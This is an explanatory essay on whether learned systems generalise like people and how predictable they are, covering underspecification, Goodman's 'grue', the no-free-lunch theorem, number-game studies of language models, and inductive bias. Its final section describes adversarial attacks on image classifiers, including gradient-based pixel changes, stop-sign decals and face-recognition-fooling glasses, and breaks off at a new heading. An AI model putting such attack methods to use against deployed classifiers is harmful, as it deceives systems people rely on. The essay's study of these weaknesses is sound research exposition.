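# Whether machine-learning systems reason from experience as people do, and how far their outputs can be predicted

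## The claim and the argument for it

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers to fit data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote by hand. Image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots are both learned systems. Developers train large language models on very large amounts of text to predict what piece of text comes next. Writers often call learned systems alien, usually meaning that they draw conclusions from experience in ways unlike a person's and therefore behave unexpectedly in new situations.

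The claim is older than chatbots, and David Berreby made it to general readers in the Nautilus magazine article *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015). Researchers had by then found a pattern of wavy lines that an image classifier labelled a starfish with at least 99.6 percent confidence. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat five of the world's top players, one of whom thought it played like an alien, according to the German broadcaster DW. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of today's general-purpose systems "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

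People seldom give the full argument that any of this makes learned systems hard to predict. That argument depends on how training works.

### How training works

To build a program that tells photographs of oranges from photographs of avocados, for example, engineers collect a few thousand photographs and label each one. The program is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and produces two scores, one for "orange" and one for "avocado". The parameters start at random values, so the scores are meaningless before training.

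Then a loop starts. An error measure compares the scores with the label, and comes out large when the wrong fruit has the higher score. The training algorithm works out, for every parameter, whether nudging it up would make the error bigger or smaller, and moves it slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $L(\theta)$ for the average error on the examples, one step replaces $\theta$ with

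$$\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ records how steeply the error rises with each parameter, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. After many steps the scores mostly match the labels. The engineers fix the parameters and give the program photographs that it has not met before.

In this process, "orange" is only a label. Any parameter setting that reproduces the labels has a low error, regardless of how the score is computed from the pixels.

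Modern systems arrange the formula in layers, as a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in an image network, the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. These features emerge during training without anyone coding them. A language model is trained through the same loop, with whatever comes next in the text serving as the label. This stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for outputs they want and negative feedback for outputs they don't.

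### The argument in four premises

Generalisation is what a learner concludes about cases it has not met, given those it has. The argument makes four claims about it:

1. Evidence alone does not settle what to conclude about new cases.
2. Learned systems fill that gap differently from people.
3. People predict a system by supposing that it generalises as a person would.
4. Differences between the system and a person stay hidden in familiar cases and show in novel ones.

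If all four hold, people will often mispredict learned systems in novel situations.

Suppose every orange in the fruit sorter's training photographs was ripe. A rule based on colour would then separate oranges from avocados perfectly, and so would a rule based on shape. The photographs give no reason to prefer either rule for fruit they don't include, such as a green orange. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a classifier of this kind, which could learn to rely on colour alone even though other features would work as well. A person who knows the fruit would also use shape and peel. A packing-shed manager who watches the sorter handle ten thousand ripe oranges correctly therefore expects it to recognise a green one. If it has learned the colour rule, it will put the green orange with the avocados. She couldn't have discovered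 this by watching it sort ripe fruit, because there the colour rule gives the same results as her own way of sorting.

The premises are not equally secure. Premise 1, about evidence, is close to a point of logic, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed it at work in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, the labelled examples that engineers keep back from training and use as a test. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that sets off the random choices in training). Then they ran stress tests, with inputs chosen to probe some behaviour that matters in use. Models that had tied on the held-out data came apart on the stress tests, in computer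 vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. (This makes trouble for the argument too. If copies from one recipe generalise differently from one another, there is no single machine way of filling the gap, and a forecaster who assumes a human way may be right about one copy and wrong about the next.)

Premise 2 is an empirical matter, and it could hold for one kind of system or task and fail for another.

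Premise 3 is about people. Berreby observed that when somebody sees Jesus in a piece of toast, others can understand the mistake because everyone shares the same mental system for seeing, whereas a network's mistakes come from some other system. Solon Barocas, then at Princeton, told him that people who write algorithms "want to humanize things". This is an informed impression that needs experimental support. Experience can also undo this premise more easily than the others. A manager who has lost one crate to green oranges will stop assuming that the sorter sees fruit as she does. The conclusion then fails for her, even though the sorter is as unlike her as before.

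Premise 4 makes the errors hard to foresee, and ordinary testing helps make it true. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score on them shows only that the system does well on more cases of the same kind. Berreby's article describes a real case from 2012, in which an essay-grading system for the Educational Testing Service gave a perfect score to a text by Les Perelman, a former writing professor at MIT. The text had big words and neat sentences but no real argument (it blamed the cost of college on excessive pay for teaching assistants). In ordinary essays, big words and neat sentences presumably go along with good writing, so a reader who looks for sense and a program that scores by vocabulary would mostly agree.

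The premises do not establish how often "often" is. That depends on how many of the new cases are ones where the two ways of generalising give different answers.

### The stronger conclusion

The conclusion concerns only guesses that people make by imagining a person in the system's place. The four premises do not support the much stronger claim that nobody can predict learned systems by any means. The manager could test the system on photographs of green oranges. Berreby also describes a case in which one network's answer was a good guide to another's. After reading about the wavy lines, Dileep George, cofounder of the AI firm Vicarious, pointed a different object-recognition program, an app on his phone, at the same picture. It also returned "starfish", a label that hardly anyone would have guessed by looking.

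Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, comes closest to the strong claim, though he makes it only about systems smarter than any person, not about learned systems in general. He supposes, for the sake of contradiction, that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that no person could accurately predict its decisions.

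Yampolskiy seems wrong to infer that anyone who can predict a decision must be as smart as whatever made it. The inference holds for someone who predicts by finding the best move unaided, but not for someone who runs a copy of the program on the same input and reads off the result. Yampolskiy himself cites Stephen Wolfram's thesis that complex programs cannot be predicted without running them. He also grants that statistical predictions can still be better than random. In his example, the developers of the chess program Deep Blue could not predict its moves but could predict that it would play to win.

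The proof would also apply to a system that thought entirely as humans do, as long as it was smarter, so it does not depend on the system being strange. A beginner at chess, for example, cannot predict a grandmaster's moves.

A more modest argument appears in *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The essay argues that if an AI system of roughly human ability does not work internally as people do, familiarity with human minds no longer helps anyone understand what it is trying to do. People would then lose the most natural way to predict what it will do, but they could still use other methods.

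### Different answers and different steps

That essay is about how a system works inside, whereas the starfish was a strange answer. "Alien" covers both, but either can occur without the other. A machine and a person differ in judgement when they give different answers, or make different errors, on the same inputs. They differ in process when they reach an answer, perhaps the same one, by different steps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, draw nearly the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like people in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms.

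When a machine-learning system labels a picture of wavy lines "starfish", its judgement differs from a person's. A pocket calculator adding 47 + 38 differs from a schoolchild only in process. The child adds seven and eight, writes down five and carries one, while the calculator passes electrical signals through a fixed arrangement of logic gates. Both get 85, and anybody who can add can predict the calculator's answer to every sum that fits its display. So a machine that works through unfamiliar steps can still give familiar, predictable answers.

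The same process can also produce different judgements. Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian theorist of online learning, once asked a Mexican audience what goes with the word "Wayne". They said Bruce, and he told them that Canadians would say Gretzky, after the hockey player. As far as anyone can tell, both groups answer by the same sort of association but draw on different experience. A difference in judgement also need not prevent prediction. Once the manager knows that the sorter goes by colour, she can predict its mistakes as easily as its successes.

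Still, if a system works differently from people, that is some reason to expect its answers to differ somewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that because image classifiers are so unlike brains underneath, they should fail in different ways, even where their results largely match people's. They compare this to flight, which evolved independently in separate lineages, with different equipment that works better or worse in different conditions. The expectation seems sensible, but it doesn't let us predict which inputs the classifiers will fail on, and as the calculator shows, there may be very few.

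### Do people and networks learn alike?

The paper by Ilievski and colleagues is a broad defence of premise 2, the claim that machines generalise differently from people. It grew out of a May 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in September 2025. In their account, people form sparse abstractions, concepts and rules; they also reason about causes and use analogy to apply what they have learned to new domains. Statistical machine learning, which includes deep learning, produces patterns of association and probability distributions, which fail on tasks too far from the training data. They argue that because people and machines use different processes, they arrive at different products, which generalise differently.

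Some of the gap comes from vocabulary. Benjamin Paaßen, a co-author, says in Nienhaus's *Humans and Machines Learn Differently*, a Bielefeld University news item, that the word generalisation "means completely different things for AI and humans". Cognitive scientists mostly use it to mean forming concepts, while machine-learning researchers mostly use it to mean predicting accurately on new data. The claim also does not apply equally to all machine methods. Ilievski and colleagues think that methods which start from an explicit theory often generalise as people expect, since anyone can inspect the theory, and that methods which compare a new case with stored ones use a principle close to human generalisation.

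In a September comment, Downes (2025) took the opposite view from the paper, repeating his long-held position that people and artificial neural networks learn in more or less the same way. He objected that much of the paper's case rests on older machine learning, such as the no-free-lunch theorem of 1997, by which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. He wrote that when the paper turns to recent generative systems, its argument changes from "it can't" to "we don't know how it does it".

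This point has some merit. In a summary table, Ilievski and colleagues mark statistical methods as unable to learn from a few samples, but in the text they credit large language models with remarkable abilities to do so. They explain that the table is scored strictly, with no partial marks. They say that the newer models' powers of generalisation are only partly understood and do not necessarily match human expectations. This is a much weaker claim than that the models cannot generalise, but it is the relevant one for the argument about prediction.

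Downes's positive case comes from connectivism, a theory of learning that he and George Siemens developed. Downes (2022), in *Connectivism*, defines learning as the addition, loss, strengthening or weakening of nodes and connections in a network, and holds that all networks learn, including societies as well as brains. In brains, neurons that fire together come to connect; in artificial networks, corrections change the connections, as in the training loop. This account could be entirely true without refuting premise 2, because networks that learn by the same kind of rule can still differ in layout and in what they have been exposed to. His Mexican and Canadian audiences differ in this way, and he says that human and computer learning are "not going to be exactly the same". His objection does more to weaken the paper's explanation of the difference. If human concepts are patterns of connection,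 the contrast between abstraction in people and association in machines is less sharp than Ilievski and colleagues make it.

They think people and machines can generally work together if their results agree, even if they reach them by different steps. The steps start to matter when the results differ, as when a program predicts one type of tumour and the doctor diagnoses another, and the two have to resolve the disagreement. Experiments would be needed to show how often such disagreements occur on new cases. Their paper is a review and Downes's comment is a single paragraph, and neither measures this.

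## Why the same evidence can support different conclusions

The fruit sorter illustrated premise 1, because its photographs fitted a colour rule and a shape rule equally well. A bigger collection that included green oranges would remove this ambiguity but leave others.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

The best-known example is "grue", a word the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). With a cutoff at, say, the start of 2036, an object is grue if somebody observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, one first dug up in 2036 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. No stone has to change colour for this. Digging up more emeralds before 2036 doesn't help us choose between the two claims, because each new one fits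 both.

Goodman argued that "grue" looks like a trick, with a date in its definition, only because we start from "green" and "blue". He introduced a mirror-image word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first observed before 2036 and otherwise green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2036, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the trick. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that a person can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is grue. That does seem to be a real difference, though it exists partly because eyes respond to colour and not to dates. A program that received a date stamp with every photograph could learn either word.

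Goodman's own solution was that people rely on "green" because they have a long record of successful predictions with it. He called this entrenchment. The record belongs to a community, though, and a learner with a different past could have different categories entrenched. (Cameron Buckner, a philosopher, has since applied the riddle to neural networks.)

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, looked for the answer in similarity. Two green emeralds strike people as more alike than a green one and a blue one that both count as grue, so people expect the next emerald to be green. He thought nothing was "more basic to thought and language than our sense of similarity", but he found the notion scientifically dubious. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says this sense is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature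 and leads to reasonably successful expectations. He adds that it changes as a person matures, and that science eventually uses standards of similarity very different from the ones people start with.

This account also explains why people are good at predicting one another. Quine observed that people can easily learn a word from examples because their sense of what resembles what is close enough to that of the people around them. A child who hears "orange" a few times, with a ripe fruit in view, will mostly go on to apply the word where the parents would. The evolutionary explanation of why people agree does not extend to the fruit sorter, which has no such ancestry, though the sorter may still group things as people do.

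### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Ilievski and colleagues cite and Downes considers dated, puts Goodman's point in numerical terms. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that requires only counting.

Twenty photographs, each of an orange or an avocado, can be labelled in $2^{20}$ ways, a little over a million. Once the labels of fifteen are known, $2^5 = 32$ of those labellings still fit. Each of the other five photographs is an orange in sixteen of these and an avocado in the other sixteen. In general, with $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ inputs already labelled, $k^{n-m}$ labellings fit the evidence, and each possible label for an unlabelled input appears in exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them.

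So if all labellings count equally, every learner gets half of the new photographs right on average. That includes a learner that tosses a coin and one that picks whichever fruit looks less likely.

This result depends on counting all million labellings equally. Nearly all of them are patternless and give different labels to near-identical pictures of oranges. In the actual world, photographs that look alike usually show the same fruit. The theorem therefore allows some learners to do far better than others in this world, as they plainly do, but it rules out their doing so from the data alone. A learner that beats chance must favour some labellings over others before it gets any labels. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. The count does not show that people and machines have different biases.

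Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to sequences of learning problems. If every possible sequence is given equal weight, the problems a learner has already solved carry no information about the next one, so it cannot get its inductive bias from them.

They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution that bears directly on Quine's answer. In an infinite population, each creature is wired to turn every whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so every remaining creature returns those correctly. If the original population contained every possible wiring equally often, only one survivor in nineteen will return a new number correctly on the fourth day. This is the same as chance, because selection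 on the first three numbers doesn't make the survivors any more likely to get the others right.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that real evolution would not have started from a population with no bias. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that a simple circuit can compute turn up far more often than others. Natural selection can then act on this existing bias. Quine's answer still holds, but it needs this addition because selection cannot produce a useful sense of similarity from creatures with no bias.

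### The number game

Cognitive scientists study people's inductive biases with the number game. The player learns that a hidden set of numbers from 1 to 100 contains, say, 16, and judges how likely other numbers are to belong to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reproduces data in which people who know only that 16 is in the set rate 64 as about 50 percent likely to be in it. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain about the other powers of two, but they still think 24 is possible and rate 23 as extremely unlikely. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016) published a large collection of such judgements, in which people generalise both by rule ("even numbers") and by closeness ("numbers near 50").

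Bayes' rule can model this. It multiplies each candidate set's prior probability, which is how plausible the set is before any examples, by a likelihood, which is the probability of getting those examples if that set is the true one. If the examples are drawn at random from the true set, smaller sets that contain them all have a higher likelihood, which modellers call the size principle. For instance, there are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so each has a one-in-six chance of being drawn from that set, but only a one-in-fifty chance of being drawn from the even numbers up to 100. After four examples that fit both sets, the likelihood of the powers of two is $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800, times that of the even numbers.

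Now take a hidden set that contains 15, 39 and 35. Does it contain 41? Suppose that there are only two candidates, the 50 odd numbers and the 25 numbers from 15 to 39. Then 41 belongs only if the set is the odd numbers, and

$$\frac{P(\text{odd}\mid 15,39,35)}{P(\text{15 to 39}\mid 15,39,35)} = \frac{P(\text{odd})}{P(\text{15 to 39})}\times\frac{(1/50)^3}{(1/25)^3} = \frac{P(\text{odd})}{P(\text{15 to 39})}\times\frac{1}{8}.$$

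The examples favour the interval by a factor of 8. A player who initially considers "odd numbers" twice as plausible as the interval ends with odds of 2 to 8, which is a 20 percent chance that 41 belongs. A player who starts at 100 to 1 ends with odds of 100 to 8, or about 93 percent. Both have used the same evidence and calculated correctly. Prior odds of 8 to 1 would leave the two hypotheses equally likely, so players who start at 7 to 1 and 9 to 1 would give opposite answers if they had to say yes or no.

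People and language models differed widely on this case. In *COGGYM*, a project that gives published psychology experiments to models and people in matching form, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that two of the 11 participants (18 percent) thought 41 likely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had ten runs each, and all thirty answered yes and gave the same justification, that the earlier numbers are odd and so is 41.

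With only eleven people, the true share could plausibly lie between about 2 and 52 percent, though even 52 percent is far from unanimous. Running one model ten times is also more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. Wu and colleagues chose the case because the gap was so wide, and they describe their examples as "illustrative rather than representative". The case is good evidence that strong models can generalise differently from most people on an easy question, but it doesn't show how often they do.

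The closeness of 20 percent to 18 percent also doesn't show that the two-candidate calculation explains the people's answers. The 20 percent is the probability a single player would give to 41 being in the set, while the 18 percent is the share of players who said yes. If all eleven had thought 41 only 20 percent likely, probably none would have said yes. A more serious problem is that the calculation includes only one interval. Of all the intervals between 1 and 100, 930 contain the three examples, and 900 of those also contain 41. If each interval starts out equally plausible and the size principle applies, considering only intervals gives a probability of about 86 percent that 41 is in the set. A player who merely thought "numbers around here" should therefore have accepted it.

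Something else must have made most people say no. Wu and colleagues suggest that people also consider sets such as the numbers in the teens and thirties. That set has 20 members, excludes 41, and would come naturally to anyone who groups numbers by their tens digit. If this is right, the human answer depends on a rather particular way of grouping numbers, and the models' answer, "odd numbers", is if anything the simpler one.

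### What the models seem to be doing in the game

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) covered much more of the game in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, a study from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, asked it about every number from 1 to 100, and repeated everything ten times. They then compared its answers with Bigelow and Piantadosi's human data and with a Bayesian model that includes both mathematical rules and intervals.

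The measure of divergence runs from 0, for identical patterns of answers, to 1. The standard Bayesian model scored 0.36 against people and 0.56 against o1-mini. The gap was widest with a single example. After "15", people spread their guesses over nearby numbers and multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. With four examples, the Bayesian model fitted o1-mini about as well as it fitted people.

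To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn adjusted how much prior weight the Bayesian model puts on rules as against intervals. The model fit people best with 0.9 of the weight on rules, and fit o1-mini best with all of it there. When they removed parts of the model one at a time, the version that best fit o1-mini had no prior and selected whichever candidate made the examples most probable. That would explain the odd behaviour after one example, because a set containing only 15 makes 15 certain to come up, while any larger set makes it less probable.

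However, this can't fully explain how later models behave. Given 15, 39 and 35, a learner without a prior would choose "15 to 39" over "odd numbers" and reject 41, whereas the three models in Wu and colleagues' test accepted it every time. The studies used different models and instructions, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a single account of how language models play the game. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama 3 8B, and all three generalised less than o1-mini and showed no rich pattern of rules and intervals.

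One result for people is also awkward for the theory. A version of the Bayesian model without the size principle, which checks only whether a candidate contains the examples, fitted people slightly better than the standard version, at 0.33 against 0.36. (The full model did better still, at 0.30, once its weight on rules was free to vary.) So it isn't clear that people treat the examples as random draws, and other experiments have found that individuals differ in how far they do. Without that assumption, the factor of 8 in the sum above shrinks to 1, and most people's reluctance about 41 would have to come entirely from their priors. Yes-or-no answers often can't show whether two players differ in what they expected beforehand or in how they think the examples were picked.

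### Where a network's inductive bias comes from

Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network, but in *The Immortal Science of ML*, the philosopher of science Andrews (2025) argues that assumptions still enter when people formulate the problem, collect and select data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Some scientists have inferred that a network has no prior because none is written down. Andrews quotes a Royal Society and Alan Turing Institute monograph that describes the standard method as searching for hidden patterns without taking into account where the data came from, and replies that no method of induction can do this. The paper is about science, but the point also applies to the fruit sorter.

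A model's architecture, the layout of its formula, is one source of bias. Many image networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture. Such a network tends to treat an orange in the corner like one in the centre, even if all the training photographs had the fruit in the centre. The training procedure is another source of bias. It adjusts the model's settings in small steps from a random start, which makes it far more likely to reach some of the settings that fit the labels than others.

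The data affect which rule a system learns. Adding a few green oranges, or black-and-white copies of the photographs, would rule out the colour rule. The objective, meaning whatever the error measure rewards, also has an effect, but the sorter's favours neither colour nor shape. Bazigaran and Sohn suspect that o1-mini's weakness with single examples may come partly from the objective of predicting the next piece of text, though they did not test this.

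Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, isolated the effect of architecture in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer passes numbers through certain fixed curves, without which it would be little more than a linear formula. The researchers let these curves adapt to one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch with the adapted curves. On a nested arithmetic task, the standard transformer fitted its training examples perfectly but still made mistakes on new ones. With the adapted curves, it learned two to three times faster and solved the new examples. Both designs had the same data and training objective, so the difference in generalisation came from the design.

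### How general is the preference for simplicity?

One idea about these biases is that, whatever their source, they mostly amount to a preference for simple functions. A single artificial neuron shows how such a preference can exist before any training. Give it two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and let it output "yes" when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0.$$

A neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, has four possible input combinations, so there are sixteen possible yes-or-no functions of those inputs. If we draw the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the bias $b$ at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always yes" and "always no" each come up about 28 percent of the time. These two simplest functions therefore account for more than half of the draws. "Yes if exactly one input is 1" never comes up, because no values of the three numbers produce it. One neuron is an extreme case, since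 larger networks can compute that function, but it shows that the random parameters from which training starts can produce some functions far more often than others.

The case is less direct for large systems. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that image networks with little built-in structure beyond pattern detectors like those described above outperformed earlier programs that relied on hand-designed features, and that designs with weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks. If a very general bias is enough for so many kinds of data, it is presumably something like a preference for simplicity. They argue that the ideal form of this preference is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data, halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit of length, and predicts by a weighted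 vote. No computer can carry it out, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. They cite what they call preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

Simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, though, so Goodman's problem returns. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", it takes longer to say that all emeralds are green. Ebtekar and colleagues give a mathematical example. Suppose an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, in arithmetic where the numbers run from 0 to 18 and then start again at 0. The function $x$ fits, and turns 0 into 0. The function $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ also fits, but turns 0 into 9. Almost everyone prefers $x$, but any preference can be presented as a preference for simplicity if one chooses a language in which the favoured answers have short names.

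The length of a description can be measured relative to what a learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but for somebody who owns a copy, the words "text of *Hamlet*" are enough to specify it. A Solomonoff predictor with access to all the available information can provably predict worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival already contains further information about the data.

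The preference for short descriptions is near-universal, but it does not lead everyone to the same conclusions. A person and a language model could share it and still disagree about whether 41 belongs to a set of numbers, because they start with different information. "Odd numbers" may be the shortest description for one, while "teens and thirties" may be nearly as short for the other. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested in the number game.

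Teney and colleagues conclude that algorithmic tasks need inductive biases very different from those of a standard transformer, and that one design may not be best for everything. Most of the designs they tuned to one toy task, such as adding, copying or checking brackets, helped little on other toy tasks, and many did worse there than a standard transformer. Benefits carried over mainly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. But on English text and computer code, the tuned designs brought small gains that did transfer.

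The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal with unlimited computing power and count everything a trained system has absorbed as part of its starting point. Teney and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and varied only the architecture. A large model trained on years of text could be far more general than one would expect from its architecture alone. Still, the tests on toy tasks are a warning to anyone who wants to predict a particular system. Knowing that a network favours simple functions is little use without knowing which functions are simple for that network, and this can change from task to task.

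### Equally accurate models

Inductive bias also explains how two models can get the same score on a test and then disagree about other kinds of input. Suppose two fruit sorters each get 95 percent of the held-out photographs right. They can disagree on at most 10 percent of those photographs, since at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. But the test included no green oranges, so the scores don't limit how often the sorters disagree about them.

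The same thing happens in models with only two parameters. In the standard model of an epidemic, infected people pass on the disease at a daily rate $\beta$ and recover at a daily rate $\gamma$, and early on the number of cases grows at the rate $\beta - \gamma$. One modeller sets $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and another sets $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$. Both predict growth of about 10 percent a day and fit the first weeks equally well. The share $z$ of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

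$$z = 1 - e^{-(\beta/\gamma)z},$$

which gives about 80 percent for one modeller and 37 percent for the other. The early counts fix the difference between the two rates, but the final share depends on their ratio.

A network has vastly more parameters for the data to leave undetermined, which is why D'Amour and colleagues found differences between seeds. In 2026, Teney and colleagues also found that the accuracy of standard transformers varied hugely from one seed to the next on some toy tasks. They attribute this to tasks that allow more than one answer and to an architecture whose bias does not suit the task. The variation disappeared with the adapted curves. A better-suited bias can therefore reduce the unpredictability that comes from seeds.

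One of those tasks was to repeat a sequence of symbols. The standard transformer, trained on sequences of two to ten symbols, failed completely on longer ones. Changing how the network represents each symbol's position helped, and adapted curves helped further, but neither fully solved the problem. A person who had watched the standard network repeat ten symbols would hardly expect it to fail at sixteen.

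## Predictive patterns that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly to people, so that a learned system misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one. The researchers changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence according to Buckner (2020) in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Buckner also describes decals that made a recognition system read a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time.

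The two panda photographs look identical to a person, so anyone who predicts the classifier's second answer by looking at them will get it wrong.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $n$ input numbers $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "gibbon" if the total is above zero. Now add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtract $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative one. Each change pushes the total up, and the new total is

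$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, but the shift grows with the number of inputs.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so $n$ = 150,528. With $\varepsilon$ = 1/255 and $m$ = 0.01, the total rises by about 5.9. If the classifier turns totals into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a total of −3 means a 5 percent chance of a gibbon, and the increase raises that to about 95 percent.

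Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If the weights are about equally large, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. This is why the classifier still labels a grainy photograph of a panda as a panda, and why testing on grainy photographs wouldn't reveal the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same method works on a deep network because, although the network is not a single weighted sum, it behaves enough like one. An attacker can calculate how the error changes with each pixel, then alter the pixels to increase it. On handwritten digits, this made one network misread 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The changes were visible this time, but people could still read the digits easily. Training on random noise hardly helped, but when the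 researchers included altered images in training, the error rate fell to 17.9 percent. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 percent.

The argument proves that a weighted sum with enough inputs has adversarial examples, but it may not be the right explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's central assumption, that a network is close to linear around any given picture, and found that the adversarial changes cross many linear pieces. The argument also does not explain why training gives a network those weights.

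### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the weights follow patterns that do predict the labels. They define a feature as any number calculated from an image. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average over the images $x$. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary changes each image slightly to make $y f(x)$ as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but such changes can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

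Suppose one pattern has strength 1 in pictures of cats and −1 in pictures of dogs, while a fainter one has strength 0.05 in cats and −0.05 in dogs. Both predict the label perfectly. An adversary who can shift each strength by 0.1 can reverse the sign of only the faint one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using the faint pattern.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose another class at random and altered the photograph almost imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "frog". To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network from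 scratch on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a normally trained network. On a selection from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it got 87.9 percent right, compared with 96.6 percent for normal training.

A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence because every class had one fixed target, so that all the dogs, for example, were altered and labelled "frog". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would call every ordinary dog a frog. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 64.4 percent of the ImageNet ones. Its training data contained no frogs labelled "frog", yet it recognised frogs far more often than chance would predict. The alterations must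 have contained something that ordinary photographs of frogs also contain.

This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same faint patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled pictures. Shared patterns may be why Dileep George's phone app labelled the wavy lines a starfish too.

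How much a network relies on non-robust patterns also depends on its training data. Ilyas and colleagues built another set of pictures that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a network already trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was much harder to fool.

### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

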